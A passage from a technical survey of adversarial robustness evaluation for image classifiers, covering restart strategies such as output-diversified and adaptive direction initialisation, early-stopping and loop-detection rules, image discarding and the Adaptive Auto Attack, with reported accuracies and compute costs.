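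The natural fix is to define robustness for each image as the lowest probability of a correct label under any allowed perturbation, and to average that over the test set. The attack estimate is then the probability of a correct label at the perturbation the attack found. The evaluator has to measure it on fresh runs, because the search favours perturbations that happened to succeed on the runs that guided it. On randomised defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients for each APGD step and report means over five runs. They leave out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can restore the correct label. On one randomised defence, accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, while the original paper had reported 51.48%.

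Randomness also weakens the lower bound on accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) certifies randomized classifiers by sampling, so its bound holds with any probability below 1 that the evaluator chooses.

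## Choosing where the attack starts

A second run of PGD on the same image can tighten the attack estimate only if it ends at a different point from the first. PGD is deterministic after its starting point is chosen, so with the same network, loss and step size, its endpoint depends only on its starting point.

Suppose an attacker may shift a single colour value by up to 8 levels up or down, and the loss over that range has two peaks. The network still classifies the image correctly at the lower peak, at −3, but misclassifies it at the higher peak, at +6. The lowest point between the peaks is at +4. PGD with small steps only moves uphill, so it reaches the higher peak only if it starts above +4, which a uniformly random start does one time in four.

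Let *q* be the share of starting points from which the attack succeeds on an image. With *R* independent restarts, the attack succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^R$$

which is 76% for *q* = 1/4 and five restarts. An image with *q* = 1% needs 69 restarts for an even chance, and one with *q* = 2% needs 35. A starting rule that doubles *q* on the difficult images therefore saves about half the restarts they need. If no allowed perturbation breaks an image, *q* is zero and the starting rule makes no difference.

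### Uniform noise

The usual rule adds an independent random shift between −ε and ε to each colour value. Two starts chosen this way are far apart in pixel space. For an image with 3,072 colour values and a budget of ε = 8/255, the typical Euclidean distance between them is $\varepsilon\sqrt{2 \cdot 3072/3} \approx 1.42$.

However, this noise hardly changes the network's logits. A small perturbation δ changes a logit by roughly *g* · δ, where *g* is the logit's gradient. Suppose for simplicity that all entries of *g* have the same size. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the logit, all 3,072 contributions add up. If the values move at random, most contributions cancel, and the typical total is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3 \cdot 3072} = 96$. The starts therefore have almost the same logits, and PGD tends to climb to the same peak from all of them.

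Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, measured the distances between starting points on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ten starts for each of 100 images. The starting points were 1.42 apart on average, as the formula predicts, but their logit vectors were only 0.38 apart.

### Output-diversified initialisation

Tashiro and colleagues propose to pick the random direction among the logits instead. Their rule, output-diversified initialisation or ODI, draws a vector *w* with one weight per class, each uniform between −1 and 1. The weights turn the logits into a single score, $w^\top z(x) = \sum_i w_i z_i(x)$. ODI starts from uniform noise and raises this score with the update

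$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, w^\top z(x_k))\big)$$

This is the PGD update with the weighted score in place of the loss. By default, ODI takes two steps of size η = ε, which is enough to get all the way across the allowed region. PGD then starts from the resulting point and uses its own loss. Each restart draws a new *w*.

The weights determine how ODI changes each pixel. With three classes, for example, the weights might be −0.6 for "cat", 0.9 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck". If brightening one pixel by a level changes the three logits by −0.01, +0.02 and −0.03, the score rises by 0.006 + 0.018 − 0.006 = 0.018, so ODI brightens that pixel by the full 8 levels, subject to clipping. If brightening another pixel changes the logits by +0.02, +0.01 and 0, the score falls by 0.003, so ODI darkens that pixel. One backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the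 direction for all 3,072 values.

If the weights were −1 on the true class, +1 on one wrong class and 0 elsewhere, the score would be the ordinary objective of an attack aimed at that wrong class. Random weights give more varied starting points, but some of them make the network more confident in the right label.

The measurements on the same 100 images were as follows. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two gradients point the same way.

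| Average over pairs of runs | Uniform noise | ODI |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between starting images | 1.42 | 2.18 |
| Distance between their logits | 0.38 | 6.41 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients at the start | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Distance between logits after the attack | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients after the attack | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Comparing ODI with noise is slightly unfair because ODI uses gradients and noise does not. A reviewer of *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020), the conference version of the paper, asked how far apart the logits would be after two steps of ordinary PGD. The distance was 0.43, hardly more than for noise, so ODI's spread comes from the random weights.

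Most of that spread disappears during the attack. At the start, ODI's logits are 17 times as far apart as those from uniform noise, but by the end they are less than twice as far apart, because many of the PGD runs converge on the same few peaks.

The remaining gain from ODI starts is still useful. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six published defences with 20-step PGD. On five of them, going from one uniform start to twenty lowered accuracy by 0.40 to 0.80 percentage points, and replacing those twenty with ODI starts lowered it by another 0.84 to 4.50 points. On the sixth, a network trained with a method called Feature Scatter, the additional uniform starts lowered accuracy by 3.20 points and ODI lowered it by a further 16.97, to 39.52%.

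ODI's two steps make each of these runs a tenth longer, and another reviewer suspected that its advantage would disappear if plain PGD got the same number of steps. A comparison on MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network, which had its own public attack leaderboard, makes that unlikely. ODI with 20 restarts of 22 steps reduced the network's accuracy to 44.32%. A tuned PGD attack with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, about 400 times as many steps in total, reduced it to 44.51%. A tuned ODI attack reached 43.99% in 3,200 steps, while the previous best attack, which picks a new wrong class at each restart, took 180,000 steps to reach 44.03%. The last two results differ by four images, so the tuned ODI attack's gain over the previous best is almost entirely in computation.

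ODI's first run is sometimes worse than a run from uniform noise because the one direction it draws may be bad, so it makes little sense to use ODI without at least two restarts. On MadryLab's MNIST network, ODI slightly weakened a minimum-norm ℓ2 attack, raising the average perturbation from 2.218 to 2.238. Tashiro and colleagues suspect the cause is gradient masking, which would also mislead ODI's own gradient steps. ODI's settings matter very little, since varying the number of steps from 2 to 16 and the step size from ε/8 to ε changed the average accuracy by at most 0.05 points.

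### Learning the direction from earlier successes

A third reviewer asked what happens when *w* favours the true class, and whether such a start wastes computation, especially when there are few classes. With two classes whose logits move in opposite directions, ODI raises the margin whenever the true class has the larger weight, which is half the time.

Liu and colleagues make a broader version of this complaint. ODI draws its weights from the same distribution for every network, and if some directions work better on a given network, uniform draws waste restarts on the others. They ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defended networks, taking 7 initialisation steps and 30 attack steps each time, and averaged the weights behind the successful attacks. If the direction made no difference, the average weight on the true class would be about zero. They found three patterns:

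| Average weight on the true class | Average weight on the class the image ended up in | Networks with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | Most, including HYDRA, MART and Pre-training |
| Positive | Positive | Feature Scatter, Interpolation, MMA |
| Positive | Negative | Regularization |

The names refer to defences, and the grouping comes from *Supplementary Material for “Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack”*, which covers 12 networks. The first pattern is expected, since the start lowers the logit of the correct class and raises that of a wrong one. The other two are odd. On the Regularization network, successful attacks tended to begin by making the network more confident in the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest gradient masking as the reason.

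The positive weights in the middle column are weaker evidence than they look. A start that pushes an image towards "dog" makes the image more likely to end up classified as "dog", so averages grouped by final class would be positive even if every direction caused the same number of misclassifications.

The true-class weight is largely free of this problem, and on ordinary networks it is small. In some successful attacks, the image ended up in the wrong class that had the highest logit before the attack. For the eight networks that the supplement assigns to the first pattern, the average true-class weight in these cases is between −0.07 and 0.09, and on some of them it has the wrong sign for the pattern. On Interpolation and Regularization, it is 0.22 and 0.23. The case against blind sampling is thus much stronger for a few unusual networks than for the rest.

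### Adaptive direction initialisation

Liu and colleagues turn these regularities into a rule called adaptive direction initialisation, or ADI. It works as follows:

1. In the first restart, run ODI and PGD as usual. Put the weight vector of every image that breaks into a set *W*.
2. For each class, add up its weights over all vectors in *W* and keep only the sign of the sum.
3. In later restarts, draw the weight for an image's true class from the range −0.5 to 0.1 if that class's sign is negative, or from −0.1 to 0.5 if it is positive.
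4. Choose one other class at random and give it a weight of 0.8 with that class's sign.
5. Draw the remaining weights uniformly between −1 and 1.

ADI then takes gradient steps on the weighted score, as ODI does. With ten classes, eight of the ten weights stay random, so the starts remain varied. The true-class draw also allows for a wrong choice of sign, since one draw in six comes out positive even when the chosen sign is negative. The value of 0.8 is a convenient choice, as Liu and colleagues found the results insensitive to it.

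Here is an invented case with four classes, in which the first restart breaks three images:

| Broken image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a cat | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| B, a truck | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| C, a dog | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Sign | − | + | − | − |

Image D, another cat, survived. The sign for "cat" is negative, so ADI draws its true-class weight between −0.5 and 0.1 and gets, say, −0.31. It then picks "dog" at random, whose positive sign gives a weight of 0.8. The weights for "truck" and "ship" come out as 0.42 and −0.77. The new start therefore raises

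$$-0.31\,z_{\text{cat}} + 0.8\,z_{\text{dog}} + 0.42\,z_{\text{truck}} - 0.77\,z_{\text{ship}}$$

which mostly pushes the cat towards "dog". If ADI had picked "truck" instead, the weight would have been −0.8, and the start would have pushed the image away from "truck".

The example also shows an awkward feature of the published formula, which is that the sum for "dog" mixes images of dogs with images that the attack pushed towards "dog". If another image of a dog survived, ADI would usually raise its "dog" logit because the sign for "dog" is positive, even though the only image of a dog that broke had a weight of −0.4 there. Separate sums for the true class and for each rank of wrong class, which is how the supplement arranges its statistics, would avoid this.

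Keeping only the sign also has a drawback, because an average weight of 0.01 then has the same effect on later restarts as one of 0.5. If the direction made no difference, the average over *n* broken images would still differ from zero by about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. That is 0.01 for 3,000 images, so a real bias of a few hundredths would be detectable. For 20 images it is 0.13, which is larger than most of the true-class averages reported for ordinary networks, so ADI would often be following noise on a small test set.

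### Reversing the learned direction

Liu and colleagues tested ADI against ODI and against a version with the learned direction reversed. Each attack had five restarts of 30 iterations per image, plus ten initialisation steps. These are the accuracies left on 7 of the 11 networks:

| Network | Reversed | ODI | ADI | Gain of ADI over ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 60.00% | 59.91% | 59.73% | 0.18 |
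| RST | 59.81% | 59.80% | 59.63% | 0.17 |
| MART | 56.86% | 56.58% | 56.48% | 0.10 |
| Feature Scatter | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% | 0.39 |
| Sensible | 41.14% | 37.95% | 37.19% | 0.76 |
| Interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% | 2.51 |
| Regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% | 2.24 |

The four networks left out, Proxy, HYDRA, Pre-training and Self-adaptive, resemble the first three, with gains of 0.10 to 0.18 points. ADI was best and the reversed version worst on all eleven networks. ADI's advantage over ODI is probably real, though tiny on most networks. The small gains are about the size of the random variation between repeated attacks, since five repeats of an ODI attack by Tashiro and colleagues differed by up to 0.12 points. But if the gains were only random variation, ADI would beat ODI on all eleven networks just once in 2,048 times.

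Reversing ADI's directions weakened the attack by only one image in 10,000 on RST, but by 12.95 points on Interpolation, far more than the 2.51 points ADI gained there. Restarts may explain why the loss was so much larger than the gain. If about half of all random directions work on Interpolation, five ODI restarts will include at least one good direction 97% of the time, which leaves ADI little to add, while the reversed version keeps steering away from the good directions.

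The comparison between ODI and ADI also combines two changes. ADI learns signs, and it concentrates the start on one wrong class while keeping the true-class weight small. The experiment doesn't include either of two controls that would separate these effects. The first would use weights of the same sizes with random signs. The second would follow a fixed rule that always lowers the true class and raises a random wrong one. On most of these networks, that rule would match the dominant pattern without learning anything, and it might do just as well as ADI.

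In a further test with 500 iterations per image, PGD from uniform noise left robust accuracy at 60.65% on a network called RLPE, compared with 59.74% for ODI and 59.65% for ODI with ADI. Across this network and three others, switching from uniform noise to ODI accounted for 84% to 96% of the total improvement. An evaluator who still uses uniform starts would therefore gain most by first switching to ODI, which ADI refines.

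#### From easy images to hard ones

ADI learns directions from the images that break in the first restart, which are the easy ones, and applies them to the images that survive. The same directions may not suit both groups. Many easy images would have broken from almost any start, so their weight vectors carry little information about which directions work, and they dilute the average without biasing it. Images that break only from particular directions are more informative, but few of them break in the first restart.

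The ablation still tests this transfer, because the two rules are identical in the first restart and can differ only on the images that survive it. On the seven ordinary networks, ADI broke only 10 to 18 more images in 10,000 than ODI. But the complete attack by Liu and colleagues, which also takes iterations away from hard images, broke only 28 to 41 more than ODI on the same networks. ADI alone found between a quarter and a half as many additional images as the complete attack, so the learned direction seems to carry over to some of the harder images.

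On these seven networks, ADI also came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack with at most 200 gradient steps per image. ADI gained the most over ODI on Feature Scatter, Sensible, Interpolation and Regularization, where weak attacks had been most misleading, but its estimates there remained 1.7 to 6.4 points above AutoAttack's. Liu and colleagues suspect at least three of these four networks of gradient masking. A gain of several points from a better starting direction is therefore mainly a sign that the network needs other kinds of attack, and a poor predictor of what the rule will gain on an ordinary network.

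### Variety within a single run

Later work has also looked for variety after the start. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, build on an attack called Auto Conjugate Gradient, or ACG. PGD moves along the sign of the current gradient $g_k$. ACG moves along the sign of

$$s_k = g_k + \beta_k s_{k-1}$$

where $s_{k-1}$ is the previous direction and the coefficient $\beta_k$, which ACG computes from the last two gradients, decides how much of it to keep. The image moves further per iteration than under APGD, and the highest-scoring wrong class changes more often along the way. A single run can thus explore several wrong classes, which ODI does by restarting.

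Yamamura and colleagues found that ACG's coefficient $\beta_k$ occasionally reached about 500. At that size, the old direction outweighs the new gradient and the attack repeats its last move. Their version, ReACG, detects this, recomputes $\beta_k$ from gradients scaled to length one, and uses the new value if it is smaller. ReACG also keeps large steps for longer. In a run of 100 iterations, it first checks the step size at iteration 43 instead of 22.

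On 30 robust networks, ReACG lowered accuracy further than both APGD and ACG in more than 90% of cases. With the DLR loss, it beat APGD by 1.08 to 1.52 points on all ten ImageNet networks and by 0.45 to 1.33 points on nine of ten CIFAR-10 networks. On the tenth, which combines two networks, APGD did better by 0.34 points. These gains are larger than ADI's on ordinary networks, but the baseline is also weaker, since APGD had no diversified starts here. The two approaches can be combined, because an ACG run can start at an ODI point.

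The same group's *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency* (2024) argues that restarts provide only limited variety. Its attack also varies the search direction and the loss, and combines this with attacks on several target classes. It outperformed other recent attacks on about 88% of 41 convolutional networks and on all ten of the more advanced networks tested.

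*MOS-Attack* (2025) starts several candidate images for the same original and optimises them together under several losses, rather than in separate runs. It then analyses which losses complement each other and uses those to build an attack that needs less computation. In both methods, much of the variety comes from the loss, because different losses can lead two runs from the same starting point to different peaks.

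## Deciding which inputs get the iterations

A better starting point makes a restart more likely to succeed. With a fixed amount of compute, the evaluator must also decide which images to restart, because steps on an image that the attack never gets the model to misclassify don't tighten the estimate.

Let $T_i$ be the number of steps the attack needs to break image *i*, with $T_i = \infty$ if it never succeeds. Let $t_i$ be the limit the evaluator sets for that image. An attack that stops on success then spends $\min(t_i, T_i)$ steps on it. With *B* steps in total, the problem is

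$$\text{maximise } |\{i : T_i \le t_i\}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \min(t_i, T_i) \le B$$

An evaluator who knew every $T_i$ would attack the images in ascending order of $T_i$ until the steps ran out. In practice, the evaluator learns $T_i$ only by running the attack, so they have to choose which images get the steps based on what happens during the run.

Suppose four images need 3, 3, 40 and 170 steps to break, a fifth never breaks, and the budget is 270 steps. An even split allows 54 steps per image and breaks the first three, with 116 steps left over. Splitting these between the other two images gives each only 112 in total, so neither breaks. If the evaluator could prove after 30 steps that the attack on the fifth image will never succeed, the fourth would have up to 194 steps available and would break. Without a proof, the evaluator could guess which of the two to drop after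 50 steps. Dropping the fifth leaves enough steps to break the fourth, but dropping the fourth leaves the remaining steps to an image that never breaks. Stopping rules that rely on a guess can therefore lose a success, unlike those that stop an attack only after proving it will fail.

### Stopping on success

Doldo and colleagues counted how many steps PGD took on twelve robust networks, with a step size of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Most successful attacks took only a few steps, with a median of three on eleven of the networks and two on the other.

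One of the twelve is ConvNeXt-L, a large ImageNet classifier that labels 77.48% of 50,000 images correctly without the attack and 58.15% under it. Running all 1,000 steps on every correctly classified image would take 38.7 million steps. Stopping on each image once the attack succeeds reduces this to 29.1 million, and more than 99% of those steps go to images the attack never breaks. The saving is roughly the share of correctly classified images that the attack breaks, so it is smallest for the most robust networks.

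The check adds almost no computation. PGD already computes the logits at every step to obtain the loss, and the logits show whether the network misclassifies the current image. Only the last image of a run needs an extra forward pass.

### Stopping on a repeated point

PGD with a fixed step size computes each point from the previous one alone. Write this as $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$, where *F* takes the gradient, moves each colour value by the step size and clips the result. Suppose that the point at step *t* equals the point at an earlier step *s*. Then

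$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t) = F(x_s) = x_{s+1}$$

and by induction $x_{t+k} = x_{s+k}$ for every *k*. All later points lie among $x_s, \dots, x_{t-1}$, which the attack has already checked without success, so the run can stop.

The proof holds only if *F* stays the same throughout the run, so the step size can't shrink. It also fails with momentum, because the next point then depends on the last two, and only a repeated pair of points would prove a loop. Finally, *F* must return the same output each time for the same input, which it doesn't if the network adds noise while classifying.

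In an example with two colour values, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. The loss always rises with the first value and is highest when the second has increased by 3.

| Step | Change to first value | Change to second value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +4 | +4 |
| 3 | +6 | +2 |
| 4 | +8 | +4 |
| 5 | +8 | +2 |
| 6 | +8 | +4 |

Step 6 returns to the point from step 4, so the run can stop instead of continuing to step 1,000. The first value has reached the edge of the budget and stays there. The second keeps jumping over the peak at +3, which steps of 2 cannot land on.

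Real loops look similar. On the CIFAR-10 network RST, Doldo and colleagues found a loop of two points in which the signs of successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. Since each sign is +1 or −1, about 15% of them flip at each step. The other signs stay the same, so the corresponding input values must be at the edge of the budget.

A fixed step size guarantees a repeat eventually, since with steps of ε/4 a mid-range colour value has only nine possible positions. But 3,072 such values give $9^{3072}$ combinations, so nothing guarantees a repeat within 1,000 steps. How soon loops appear is an empirical question, and the answer varies a lot between networks:

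| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, with or without loop detection | Median steps on surviving images | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 82 | 90.8% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 578 | 41.7% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 34 | 96.2% |
| Improving-edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| RST | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 442 | 45.7% |
| R18-ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 33 | 96.4% |

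The savings are relative to a run that already stops attacking an input once the attack succeeds. Detection saved about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet networks, but less than 2% on two of the four CIFAR-100 networks. Those two come from the same paper, so their training may be the cause. Accuracy was identical with and without detection on all twelve networks.

To avoid storing every point, Doldo and colleagues reduce each perturbation to a single number, its dot product with a fixed random vector, and look for repeats of that number. Two different points could share a number and end a run too soon, but the identical accuracies suggest that this rarely if ever mattered. On most networks, running time fell nearly as much as the step count. It fell by 35% on RST and rose by up to 2% on the two CIFAR-100 failures.

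The 90% reduction also depends on the limit of 1,000 steps, because loop detection saves the most in long runs. Surviving images on ConvNeXt-L take 91 steps on average before a loop appears, so a limit of 100 steps would leave far less to save. With that limit, the reduction was 20% to 60% in several cases.

The evaluator can also use the saved steps for restarts. Doldo and colleagues tested this on the seven CIFAR networks, restarting from a new random point whenever a loop appeared, up to 500 steps per image. Accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.34 points on five networks and rose by a few hundredths of a point on the two where loops rarely form. On R18-ddpm, lowering accuracy by 0.27 points took 14 times as many steps on the surviving images. Uniform random starts use the saved steps poorly, for the same reasons that led to output-diversified initialisation.

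### A disputed comparison with APGD

Doldo and colleagues also report that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD, the attack in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. On four of the seven CIFAR networks, accuracy was 7.3 to 11.5 points lower under PGD than under APGD. On the other three, the two attacks were within 1.3 points, and APGD was stronger on two.

RST is one of the four networks with a large gap, and Croce and Hein had tested it with the same loss, the same PGD step size and the same 500 steps in total:

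| Attack on RST | Croce and Hein | Doldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step size ε/4 | 61.86% | 62.02% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 61.47% | 69.35% |

The PGD results agree closely, but the APGD results differ by almost eight points. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, even Square, a random search that uses no gradients, brought RST down to 66.63%. An APGD run that does worse than random search on an ordinary adversarially trained network was probably set up incorrectly. The large gaps on the other three networks are similar in size and may have the same cause, so these results do not support the claim that plain PGD is often stronger.

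A narrower objection to the original comparison is that PGD, which Croce and Hein gave five restarts of 100 steps each, could have fitted in more by restarting as soon as it entered a loop. This is true, but the extra restarts gained so little that it would hardly change the outcome.

### Dropping a whole network early

Further attacks can only lower a network's estimated robustness, so evaluators can sometimes compare two networks before the evaluation is complete. Scionis and colleagues had attacked one defended network with an ensemble that used 12,000 queries per image, and they attacked a second with a reduced version that used 4,000. The second network's robustness curve was already below the first's at every perturbation size, and the remaining 8,000 queries could only have lowered it further, so they discarded the second network without running them.

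If the second curve had been higher, the evaluator could not have used this shortcut and would have had to continue. The shortcut also shows only how the full ensemble would rank the two networks. Scionis and colleagues conclude that the second network is less robust, but two upper bounds cannot prove that.

### Discarding images by their loss

When no loop appears, or the attack uses momentum or a shrinking step, the evaluator can only guess which images the attack will never succeed on. Liu and colleagues use a rule called online statistics-based discarding, which ranks the images by loss at the start of each restart and drops those with the lowest. The loss is the negative of the margin, so a low loss means the network still strongly favours the right label.

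Two formulas fix the schedule. At restart *r*, counted from zero, the share of images dropped and the number of attack steps for each remaining image are

$$\varsigma^r = \phi + r\,\iota \qquad\qquad N^r = \gamma + r\,\nu$$

Liu and colleagues set φ = 0, ι = 0.1, γ = 25 and ν = 5. Once the discarded share reaches 90%, it rises in steps of 3.5 percentage points to 97%. The number of attack steps stays at 50 after reaching it. Each restart also begins with seven initialisation steps. The next table applies these settings to 1,000 images that the attack never breaks, with each share calculated from the original 1,000.

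| Restart | Share dropped | Images attacked | Steps per image | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 900 | 37 | 33,300 |
| 2 | 20% | 800 | 42 | 33,600 |
| 3 | 30% | 700 | 47 | 32,900 |
| 4 | 40% | 600 | 52 | 31,200 |
| 5 | 50% | 500 | 57 | 28,500 |
| 6 | 60% | 400 | 57 | 22,800 |
| 7 | 70% | 300 | 57 | 17,100 |
| 8 | 80% | 200 | 57 | 11,400 |
| 9 | 90% | 100 | 57 | 5,700 |
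| 10 | 93.5% | 65 | 57 | 3,705 |
| 11 | 97% | 30 | 57 | 1,710 |

The total is about 254,000 steps, compared with 609,000 if all twelve restarts were run on every image. The first hundred images to drop out receive 32 steps each, and the last thirty receive 609 each.

The formula does not specify whether each share is a fraction of the original images or of those still being attacked. Under the second reading, the number of images would fall much faster and the total would be about 148,000 steps. The published results fit the first reading's larger total better. On most CIFAR-10 networks, they imply about 335 backward passes per surviving image, which is more than either reading gives, so the actual runs were probably somewhat longer than the printed schedule.

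#### When the gamble pays

Suppose 100 images remain, ten of which can still be broken, each with a 10% chance per restart. The evaluator has 500 restarts left. Giving every image five restarts would break 4.1 images on average. Dropping half of the images and giving the rest ten restarts each would break 6.5 on average if the retained half contained all ten breakable images, but only 3.3 if that half were chosen at random. Dropping half is better than giving every image five restarts if the retained half contains at least 63% of the breakable images.

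That threshold rises when the images are easier to break. With a 50% chance per restart, five restarts break 97% of the breakable images, so the retained half would have to contain 97% of them. Discarding images is therefore unlikely to help early in an attack and more likely to help later, which fits a schedule that drops nothing at first.

The approach assumes that images differ in difficulty and that the loss ranks them by difficulty. The step counts from PGD support the first assumption, since some images break in three steps and others remain unbroken after a thousand. On the second, Liu and colleagues ran ODI for 2,000 steps on five networks and marked every image that broke. They then repeated the attack and recorded where those images ranked by loss. At 100 steps, the images that would eventually break ranked in the top 60%. Later in the run, they ranked in the top 5%, or even the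 top 0.1%. The discarding schedule roughly matches this, since it still keeps 70% of the images after 111 steps.

Part of this pattern is automatic, because an image breaks when its loss passes zero and so has to rank near the top just beforehand. The test also counts an image as hard if this one attack fails on it for 2,000 steps, even if a different attack would break it. The five networks exclude those that Liu and colleagues suspect of gradient masking, on which the loss is most likely to be misleading.

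#### An image that breaks late

The rule removes the images that appear to need the longer runs most before those runs begin. For example, an image's loss might stay low for 40 steps of every run, then climb quickly until the image breaks at step 45. The first two restarts allow only 25 and 30 attack steps. If the image ranks in the lowest fifth by then, the rule drops it before the third restart. It would have broken in the fifth restart, which allows 45 steps, or in a single run of 100 steps.

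A similar problem arises for an image that breaks only from rare starting points. If each restart has a 5% chance of breaking the image and otherwise leaves the loss low, twelve restarts would have a 46% chance of breaking it. If the rule drops the image after two restarts, the chance is under 10%. Each such mistake leaves the attack estimate higher than it could be, though still valid.

### Adaptive Auto Attack

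Adaptive Auto Attack, or A³, combines discarding with adaptive direction initialisation, which uses earlier successful attacks to choose starting directions. It optimises the margin directly, and in each run the step size starts at ε and falls towards zero along a cosine curve. Liu and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack on 47 networks, 35 trained on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, using the same settings for every network.

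A³ lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all 47 networks, by an average of about 0.1 percentage points, or ten images in 10,000. It also used an average of 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 networks, with ODI at 100 steps per image for comparison.

| Network | ODI | AutoAttack | A³ | Reduction in forward passes | Reduction in backward passes |
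|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT, WRN-70-16 | 66.06% | 65.88% | 65.78% | 11.4× | 5.9× |
| RLPE, WRN-28-10 | 59.88% | 59.66% | 59.51% | 11.5× | 5.9× |
| MMA | 42.42% | 41.51% | 41.27% | 10.5× | 5.2× |
| Feature Scatter | 42.91% | 36.62% | 36.31% | 2.7× | 1.5× |
| Interpolation | 49.35% | 36.45% | 36.21% | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| Regularization | 19.73% | 1.35% | 0.89% | 1.4× | 2.1× |

On the first two networks, 100 steps of ODI come within 0.4 points of A³'s result. A³ uses the rest of its computation on the last few dozen images.

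As with other fast attacks, much of A³'s saving in forward passes comes from leaving out Square. On the ULAT network, AutoAttack used 51.2 million forward passes, of which 32.9 million came from Square's 5,000 tries on each of the 6,588 surviving images. Without Square, AutoAttack would use about 4.1 times as many forward passes as A³. A³ also makes two forward passes for every backward pass where one would be enough, so a better implementation could halve its forward passes. Backward passes are again the fairer comparison. APGD with the DLR loss nearly matches AutoAttack on ordinary networks with about half the backward passes, which is still a little under three times as many as A³ uses.

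The savings are much smaller on Feature Scatter, Interpolation and Sensible. On Interpolation, A³ used 5.52 million backward passes, more than the published schedule allows. Running all 9,025 correctly classified images through all twelve restarts, with none broken or dropped, would take only 5.50 million. The runs on these networks must therefore have been longer than the published description implies, and part of A³'s success there comes from the extra steps.

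A³ also needed more steps on ImageNet. On three networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, AutoAttack used about 5.5 times as many forward passes and 2.8 times as many backward passes as A³, and A³'s accuracies were 0.02 to 0.14 points lower. AutoAttack used about as much computation per surviving image as on CIFAR-10, but A³ used roughly twice as much as it had there. For ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, A³ saved as much computation as in the main comparison, but its accuracies were only 0.01 to 0.04 points lower than AutoAttack's.

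#### Adding the two rules to other attacks

Liu and colleagues also added the starting rule (ADI) and discarding (OSD) to four existing attacks and allowed 500 steps per image. I-FGSM is PGD without a random start, and MT-PGD targets a different wrong class in each restart.

| Network | Attack | Alone | With ADI | With ADI and OSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | I-FGSM | 60.77% | 59.66% | 59.50% |
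| RLPE | PGD | 60.65% | 59.61% | 59.51% |
| RLPE | MT-PGD | 60.51% | 60.11% | 59.71% |
| RLPE | ODI | 59.74% | 59.65% | 59.51% |
| Self-adaptive | I-FGSM | 54.38% | 53.36% | 53.24% |
| Self-adaptive | PGD | 54.29% | 53.37% | 53.23% |
| Self-adaptive | MT-PGD | 54.08% | 53.69% | 53.34% |
| Self-adaptive | ODI | 53.49% | 53.34% | 53.26% |
| OAAT | I-FGSM | 51.74% | 51.09% | 51.01% |
| OAAT | PGD | 51.50% | 51.08% | 51.04% |
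| OAAT | MT-PGD | 51.59% | 51.50% | 51.18% |
| OAAT | ODI | 51.13% | 51.09% | 51.00% |
| Feature Scatter | I-FGSM | 55.00% | 38.24% | 36.70% |
| Feature Scatter | PGD | 52.98% | 38.08% | 36.72% |
| Feature Scatter | MT-PGD | 50.92% | 38.41% | 36.74% |
| Feature Scatter | ODI | 38.56% | 37.92% | 36.75% |

Discarding lowered accuracy in all sixteen comparisons. On the first three networks, accuracy fell by 0.04 to 0.16 points for every attack except MT-PGD, for which it fell by 0.32 to 0.40. The consistency of the drops suggests that even the small ones are real.

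On Feature Scatter, discarding images gained 1.17 to 1.67 points. This is surprising, because the loss should be least reliable on a network suspected of gradient masking. Probably many images on this network break only after many restarts, so the extra restarts on the remaining images produced more successes than discarding lost. Extra steps may also have helped, as they seem to have done in the main comparison.

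The experiment did not include random discarding, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on ranking by loss. The best evidence for the ranking is Liu and colleagues' separate plot of accuracy against the number of passes on four networks. The attack reached the lowest accuracies in fewer passes with discarding than without it.

A³ also won a 2021 contest that Alibaba and Tsinghua University held at the computer vision conference CVPR. The organisers ran every entry on their own platform. The first two stages used 13 defended CIFAR-10 networks and two defended ImageNet networks, and entries were scored on the average share of images misclassified. A³ scored 51.10% in the final stage and came first among 1,681 teams. The result shows that the attack works well on networks and hardware its inventors did not choose, although the winning score alone doesn't show how close the other entries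 came.

### Making each step cheaper

Stopping and discarding rules reduce the number of steps, while Hou and colleagues try to reduce the computation within each step. Each layer of a network passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. PGD changes the image only slightly at each step, so the activations also change little, and recomputing all of them may be wasteful.

They measured this on two versions of an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. The relative change in a layer's input *a* is

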